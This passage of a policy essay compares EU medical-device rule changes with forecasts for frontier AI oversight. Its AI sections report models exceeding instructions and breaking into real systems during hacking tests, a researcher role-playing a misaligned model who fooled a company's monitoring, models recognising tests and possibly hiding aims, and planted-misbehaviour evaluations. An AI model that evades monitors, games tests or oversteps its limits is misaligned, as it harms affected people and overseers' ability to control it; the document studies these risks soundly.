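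For those 24 types, the biggest change was who checks them. Kyhlstedt argues that the old law already required software to be safe and properly tested, but that nobody outside the company had to look at Class I software. In Class IIa, a notified body audits the maker before sale and every year afterwards, and reviews the technical documents for a sample of products.

This was justified, because a review of phone apps that assess skin cancer risk had found their performance poor and variable. If such an app wrongly reassures someone, they may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread, and the company may never hear about it. However, the RIVM count shows only how the new rules would classify the 24 types. It doesn't show that all of them were dangerous, and a single type can include both good and bad products.

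### Too few reviewers

The new regulation was due to apply in May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. By February 2020, governments had authorised only 11 notified bodies under the new regulation, compared with 58 still working under the old law, a number that had been falling for several years.

Existing devices had to meet the new requirements too, so thousands of makers needed reviews from this small group of notified bodies. In 2023 the EU gave existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says the EU did this because notified bodies lacked capacity, makers were unprepared and critical devices might disappear from the market.

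This was pressure-driven loosening, since nobody had new data showing that the older devices were safe enough to wait. It may still have been right, because patients can also be harmed when a hospital can't get a device. But it kept products on sale without the outside check that lawmakers had decided they needed. Kyhlstedt had warned about this for self-certified software and suggested that health services approve only products shown to meet the new requirements.

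By December 2025 the number of notified bodies had risen to 51, but the European Commission concluded that longer deadlines had not solved the underlying problems. On 16 December it proposed changing the law itself.

### "Well-established technology"

The proposal defines a group of devices that would face lighter requirements because people already understand them. The current law instead lists particular products. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, a "well-established technology device" must:

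- belong to a generic group of devices
- have a simple, common and stable design
- have no association with safety issues
- have well-known clinical performance
- have a long history of use in the EU.

The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* gives sutures and dental fillings as examples. It covers the proposal because the changes would apply in Northern Ireland.

These criteria nearly describe a product for which evidence-based loosening works. A stable design keeps *k* high, and a long history provides many uses. Known performance and a lack of safety issues suggest that the product's failures are visible and rare.

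But the criteria depend on somebody having looked for failures. A device can have "no association with safety issues" because it is safe or because doctors don't connect the injuries with it. The definition also relies on words such as "simple", "stable" and "long history", which Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes as open to interpretation. Most EU governments welcomed the idea but wanted clearer criteria, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

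The EU has already acted on the same idea by extending its lists of device types that face lighter requirements. Russo (2026), in *New EU rules make it easier to keep trusted medical devices*, reports that since 24 July 2026, 67 types of implant and Class III device have not needed new clinical investigations, up from 12. A simpler review now covers 35 types of Class IIb implant, also up from 12. Makers must still evaluate the existing clinical data and monitor their products after sale.

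Russo works for MedTech Europe, an industry association, and gives no failure rates for the added devices, but the argument is reasonable. If surgeons have used a type of suture for decades, a new trial with a few hundred patients would probably add little. Russo also points out that nobody wanted to pay for such trials, so some familiar products had struggled to stay on sale.

### What Europe eased on evidence

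The reasons for the other changes are more mixed:

| Change | Status | Main reason given | Kind of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time for existing devices | In force | Too few reviewers, risk of shortages | Pressure-driven |
| Fewer new trials for 67 device types | In force | Long record of safe use | Mostly evidence-based |
| General definition of well-established technology | Proposed | Lower risk than others in the same class | Evidence-based, if someone checks the record |
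| Lower class for some accessories and reusable instruments | Proposed | Class doesn't match the actual risk | Reasoning about harm |
| No routine renewal of certificates every five years | Proposed | Cost and delay | Mostly pressure-driven |
| 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents | Proposed | Administrative burden | Pressure-driven |

Reclassifying accessories needs little new data. The European Commission notes that a simple screwdriver for a pacemaker, for example, is currently in the same highest-risk class as the pacemaker. It also notes that scalpels for heart and brain surgery are in a higher class than scalpels for knee surgery, although the main concern with all of them is proper cleaning and sterilisation.

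Software gets much less relief. According to Borrás in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, almost all medical software would stay in Class IIa or above. If the Commission had only been giving the industry what it wanted, it would probably have eased this rule too. The difference suggests that a product's risk and record had some influence on which rules the Commission relaxed, even if shortages explain the timing. The FDA had similarly mixed motives when it released hospital beds from review in 1996.

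Other changes would apply widely, whatever a device's record. Notified bodies would examine the technical documents of fewer low- and medium-risk devices. They could audit makers every two years instead of every year if there were no safety issues, and would make unannounced visits only with a reason. The European Commission estimates that the measures would save more than €3 billion a year.

The Commission's evaluation found that the 2017 law was improving safety, but often at disproportionate cost, and that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to get. These findings are a good reason to look for savings, but they don't show that devices have become less risky, or which checks could be removed without more patients being hurt.

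The Commission also decided not to carry out an impact assessment comparing the likely effects of different options. It considered one unnecessary and inappropriate given the timing, and saw no viable alternatives to its measures. In 2024 the European Parliament had called for a revision, but only after a thorough impact assessment, according to *S&Ds*, a statement from the Parliament's centre-left S&D Group. When the Commission asked for public comments in 2025, about 61% of the 427 submissions came from companies and business associations, and one came from a consumer organisation.

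The proposed cuts to reporting could make later decisions harder. Makers currently send regular safety updates that include sales and usage figures, which can provide the denominator the FDA lacked for defibrillators. After the first year, updates for Class IIb and III devices would go from yearly to every two years. Makers of Class IIa devices would produce them only when necessary. The regulator would still hear quickly about deaths and serious public health threats, because those reporting deadlines would stay the same, but it could take longer to notice that a common, less serious failure was becoming more frequent.

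The proposal also tightens some requirements. Cybersecurity would become an explicit safety requirement, and joint European teams would help check notified bodies at least every two years. These checks should help with one weakness of the old system, which is that notified bodies are private reviewers paid by the manufacturers they assess.

### An unfinished reform

The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026.

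EU governments adopted their joint position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI in devices would leave gaps in safety. Its members have a financial interest in those checks. It suggested reducing checks and costs only for makers that can demonstrate high quality and safety. Harrison.ai's petition is similar, but it would remove outside checks for proven makers rather than reduce them.

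The Parliament and governments still have to agree on a final text, which the UK government expected the EU to adopt in the second quarter of 2027. They could make the definition of well-established technology much more useful by specifying how many years or uses count as a long history and how makers should look for failures. Otherwise, two notified bodies could examine the same record and disagree about whether a device qualifies.

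## Which pattern frontier AI is likely to follow, and what signals would show it

Under the European definition, a well-established device has a stable design and a long history of use. No frontier AI model has either, because developers usually replace their best model within months. But a model's abilities can be much older than the model itself. Writing a passable fake news story was a frontier ability in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, and people have now had seven years to see how that ability is used.

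A forecast has to separate the requirements on a fixed level of ability from the requirements on whichever models are the most capable at the time, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer spends two weeks testing this year's best model for a dangerous ability and six weeks testing next year's, and by then no longer tests new models that are only as capable as this year's. Requirements on this year's level of ability have fallen from two weeks of tests to none, while requirements at the frontier have tripled. People who track different sets of requirements will disagree about whether AI rules are getting stricter.

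The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In 2025 it found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking. Later tests found a narrower gap. AISI warns that these results can't be used to predict whether open models will also match the larger jumps of spring 2026.

An ability will probably lose its safety requirements once people can download a model that has it without safeguards, because safeguards on one company's model then prevent little. This can happen without anyone showing that the risk is under control, so it is closer to pressure-driven loosening than to evidence-based loosening. The danger may well remain, leaving others to deal with it, such as the owners of the networks that attackers target.

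### Four groups of abilities

The features that helped sort the earlier cases lead to different forecasts for different abilities. The forecasts in this table cover roughly the next three years and assume that models keep improving at about their recent pace.

| | Widespread abilities, such as drafting text | Help with biological weapons | Hacking | Automated AI research, with a risk of misaligned models |
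|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product? | The ability is, the models aren't | No | No | No |
| Failures seen? | Often | Perhaps only after an attack | Often late | Perhaps not, if a model hides them |
| Harm limited and reversible? | Usually | No | Varies | Not in the worst case |
| Adversary? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Possibly the model |
| Postmarket controls? | Yes | Weak | Some | Weak |
| **Forecast for a fixed level of ability** | Looser | Little change | Looser once it spreads | Unclear |
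| **Forecast at the frontier** | Not applicable | Tighter | Tighter | Tighter, with reversals |

Drafting, translating and summarising text are the AI uses most like spinal screws. People use models for these tasks on an enormous scale, and most mistakes affect one user, who can often correct them. Even if a regulator heard of only one in 1,000 serious failures, a billion uses without a report would put the serious failure rate below 3 in a million. Requirements on these abilities themselves should keep loosening.

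But when a hospital uses the same model to suggest diagnoses, mistakes are much harder to see, and the FDA's treatment of image-reading software suggests that regulators will keep checking some of these products individually. The forecast is also weaker for slow harms. If heavy reliance on AI gradually erodes people's skills, the harm could go unnoticed for years because users are satisfied.

### Help with biological weapons

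The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory found little effect, but it tested models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

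The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, copying DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

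So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably not have found a statistically significant difference. The other results suggest that AI may have helped. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling.

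The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or suggested the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI found the models less helpful by the end than they had in the second week.

AI appears to help beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose a bit more than threefold; the study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. A test of knowledge alone would overstate how much these models helped in the laboratory.

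The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models were less dangerous than their test scores suggested, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, so a trial like this can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. Some of the findings should carry over, because newer models don't improve users' manual skill, but better advice about sequences and materials would remove one of the obstacles that participants met. The trial also studied lone beginners, whereas Anthropic's newest threshold for biological weapons concerns well-funded teams that lack a rare specialist.

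Waiting for field evidence is not a real alternative. Few people try to make such weapons, so years without an attack would test the safeguards only a few times, and one success could kill a great many people. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap, which the company did not notice at the time.

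Requirements for frontier AI will therefore probably tighten, and developers may have to include laboratory trials in their evidence. Loosening the requirements for a given level of ability would be reasonable if several larger trials, each using current models, showed that any effect was small. If the ability becomes widespread before then, rules on developers will achieve less, and governments will probably require more of the companies that sell DNA and laboratory supplies.

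### Hacking

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small company network with weak defences. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

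The institute tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its networks before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the team had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

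Twelve runs are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation behind it puts GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate below about 22%. Even on this cautious estimate, the model could break into this network nearly four times out of five.

However, the test conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with them on. The test is strong evidence of a jump in ability but much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company.

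Other measurements also show rapid progress. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could handle, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold.

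Developers have responded by strengthening safeguards. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking. One way a model can qualify for that rating is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, eight of them would give about an even chance that at least one got through. In practice they aren't, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. Still, a refusal rate that would be excellent for accidental misuse can be too low to stop someone who keeps trying.

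Requirements on the most capable hacking models will probably keep tightening, at least until defenders can repair software about as fast as attackers can find flaws in it. Requirements on models with today's level of ability probably won't keep tightening in the same way. If open models reach that level within a year or so, limiting access to one company's model will no longer protect much, and the burden will shift towards software makers and network owners. The American three-day repair deadline is an early sign of this shift.

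### Automated AI research and misaligned models

A company could lose control of its research without realising it if it leaves most of the work to a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend. If the model also hides its aims, the product is working against the people testing it, and it may pass a test only because it recognised the test.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed the low risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models as of July mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the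 public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. But the reason METR gave for the low risk has an important consequence, which a simple calculation can illustrate:

chance of catastrophe ≤ (chance that the model is dangerously misaligned) × (chance that it is able to do great harm, if misaligned) × (chance that safeguards fail to stop it)

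Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three factors are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.5. The limit is then 1 in 20,000, mainly because the middle factor is so small. If a later model's greater ability raises that factor to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the limit becomes 1 in 40, which is 500 times higher. A safety argument that relies on limited ability therefore stops being valid as ability rises, even if every test result in it was correct.

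METR's earlier reviews show the argument becoming harder to make. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of sabotage, partly because of their limited abilities. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

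A month later, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, it assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic provided, such as scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, and ran a few tests of its own. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning in the title of their METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

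Access has improved in the meantime. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment on much of the detail.

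Testers working inside an AI company can find problems that outside tests would miss. In a trial that METR described in June, one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. However, the researcher planned in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had seen them. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This safeguard depends on models continuing to reason where monitors can read it.

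Requirements on these models will probably tighten as their research ability rises, because the current case for low risk will stop working. Reversals are also likely, since research ability would give a developer the greatest advantage over its rivals. I would be wary of any firm forecast for a fixed level of research ability, because nobody has agreed what evidence would show that such a model is safe. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature across the field when there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on such tests.

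### Three views of the next few years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for loosening in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects depend on how people use it, and that adoption is slow, as it was with electricity. Hospitals, banks and factories have to redesign their work around a new tool, and they are most careful where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient to misuse and accidents over restricting the models.

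If they are right, much more evidence still applies after a change of model than one would expect from the frequent releases. A bank that replaces its AI model keeps its procedures for checking payments, its experience of past mistakes and its liability to customers. The share of evidence that carries over, *k* in the earlier calculation, may be low for the model but high for the bank's whole system. Regulators could then loosen requirements for one use at a time as records accumulate. The trial with beginners also supports this view, since laboratory work limited the value of advice that looked impressive on a computer.

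Their argument that slow adoption gives regulators time fits hacking and automated research less well. An attacker doesn't need a hospital's permission or a redesigned office to use a new tool, and an AI company can use its newest model for research before anyone outside the company has seen it.

Amodei argues for tightening because the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, bad choices become more harmful as AI overtakes people in more fields. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress, but opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

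Amodei also expects good practices to spread through competition. People who join Anthropic because of a safety practice can tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says this often makes those companies more interested in the practice. This may work for inexpensive practices that attract staff, but it is less likely to work for a long delay that costs billions, as Anthropic's decision to drop its implied pause suggests. Anthropic could also benefit from laws that slow its rivals, so Amodei's proposals deserve the same scrutiny as CATL's role in China's battery standard.

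The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes no policy recommendations, but some of its findings support the same forecast. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make weapons. Regulators often tighten requirements for a new product because of similar uncertainty.

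A third view is that requirements loosen under competition and tighten after accidents, much as Coffee described for finance. The events of 2026 fit this view rather well. Competition weakened Anthropic's promises in February, and incidents later prompted more caution. Cotra reports that after a series of cases in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve safety. AISI also stopped giving models internet access by default after an incident in its own tests.

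I think requirements for frontier AI will most likely continue these swings while rising overall. Accidents and competition explain when requirements change, but each new dangerous ability tends to add new tests or safeguards. Companies are more likely to abandon promises to stop than promises to report, because a company loses far more by stopping when its rivals continue. For older abilities, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast seems more accurate.

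AI progress could also slow down. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, leaves open whether a settled period would need heavier or lighter rules than the present one. The earlier cases also suggest that slower change does not always lead to lighter rules. When a product stops changing, evidence accumulates and *k* rises, but the evidence may be unfavorable. Detailed standards are also easier to write for a stable technology. The United States reinstated its antilock requirement for truck brakes once the equipment had matured, and the requirement has stayed in place.

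### How to tell which forecast is right

The most useful thing to measure is how much evidence carries over from one model to the next, and evaluators could measure it directly. Before testing a new model, they would predict how often it will fail each test, using only evidence from older models, and then compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions stayed accurate over several generations, regulators would have a good reason to ask for less new evidence each time.

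So far the signs are discouraging. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its sabotage assessment would also apply to future models within a stated range. Its August 2026 report still uses experience with earlier models as part of its case, but lists as a limitation that abilities and behaviour may change suddenly with scale. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. On that measure, a reassuring record from the older models would have misled people about the new one.

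People can also test whether outside evaluators could detect a higher risk. A developer or government could train some models to misbehave in hidden ways, mix them with ordinary ones and ask evaluators to find them. If the evaluators caught all of 30 such models, the rule of three would put their chance of missing one below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This would be a minimum standard, because natural misalignment might be harder to find than the planted kind.

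Incident rates need even more care. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In another case, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs. The apparent rate depends almost entirely on the denominator:

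| What the count covers | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All records in Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Hacking tests that might have had internet access, in its first search | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs with internet access | 9 in 43 | About 1 in 5 |

These rates measure different things, and the AISI runs all used one kind of challenge. But most of the 481 million records gave a model little or no chance to break into anything, so the first rate is almost meaningless as a measure of safety. A useful count would cover occasions when a model could have done harm. It would also have to allow for missed cases, since Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August.

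A threshold that changes as a model approaches it is a warning sign, although the reason can be innocent, since companies learn how badly a rule fits when they first have to apply it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and that same month Anthropic narrowed its definition of automated research. The direction of such changes is stronger evidence than their timing, because companies that were only correcting mistakes should make thresholds easier to reach about as often as harder.

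Postmarket controls could replace some of the pre-release checks that developers remove, and they could be unusually strong for models that run on a company's own servers. The company can withdraw such a model in hours, while defibrillator makers had to trace more than two million machines. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen, and withdrawal comes too late if the model has already caused irreversible harm. The case for replacing checks before release with monitoring afterwards is therefore much stronger for a hosted writing assistant than for a downloadable model that is good at hacking.

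Finally, it helps to know who wants a change and what they offer to support it. When surgeons asked for easier rules on spinal screws, they could cite years of operations, but a developer that asks for an easier threshold just before a launch can usually offer only its schedule as a reason.

| Signal | Present reading | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| How much evidence carries over between models | Apparently little, and newer models sometimes behave worse | Accurate predictions for several new models in a row would favour loosening |
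| Whether outside testers could detect a higher risk | Doubtful, though their access is improving | Finding nearly all planted problems would make low ratings more credible. Repeated misses would favour tightening |
| Incidents per use | Few serious cases known, with no common denominator | A low rate per chance to do harm, across several companies, would favour loosening. A rising one would favour tightening |
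| Whether companies rewrite thresholds shortly before reaching them | Sometimes at Anthropic, though in November it declared a threshold met before any current model had reached it | More late changes that make thresholds harder to reach would point to pressure-driven loosening |
| Whether postmarket controls replace what developers remove | Partly. Anthropic added reports when it dropped its implied pause, but a report can't stop a release | Regulators with the power and skill to withdraw models quickly would make lighter checks before release safer, except where harm is irreversible |
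| Who asks for the change | Mostly developers, in both directions | Requests from independent evaluators or users, with data, would suggest evidence-based loosening. Requests from developers facing a deadline would suggest the opposite |
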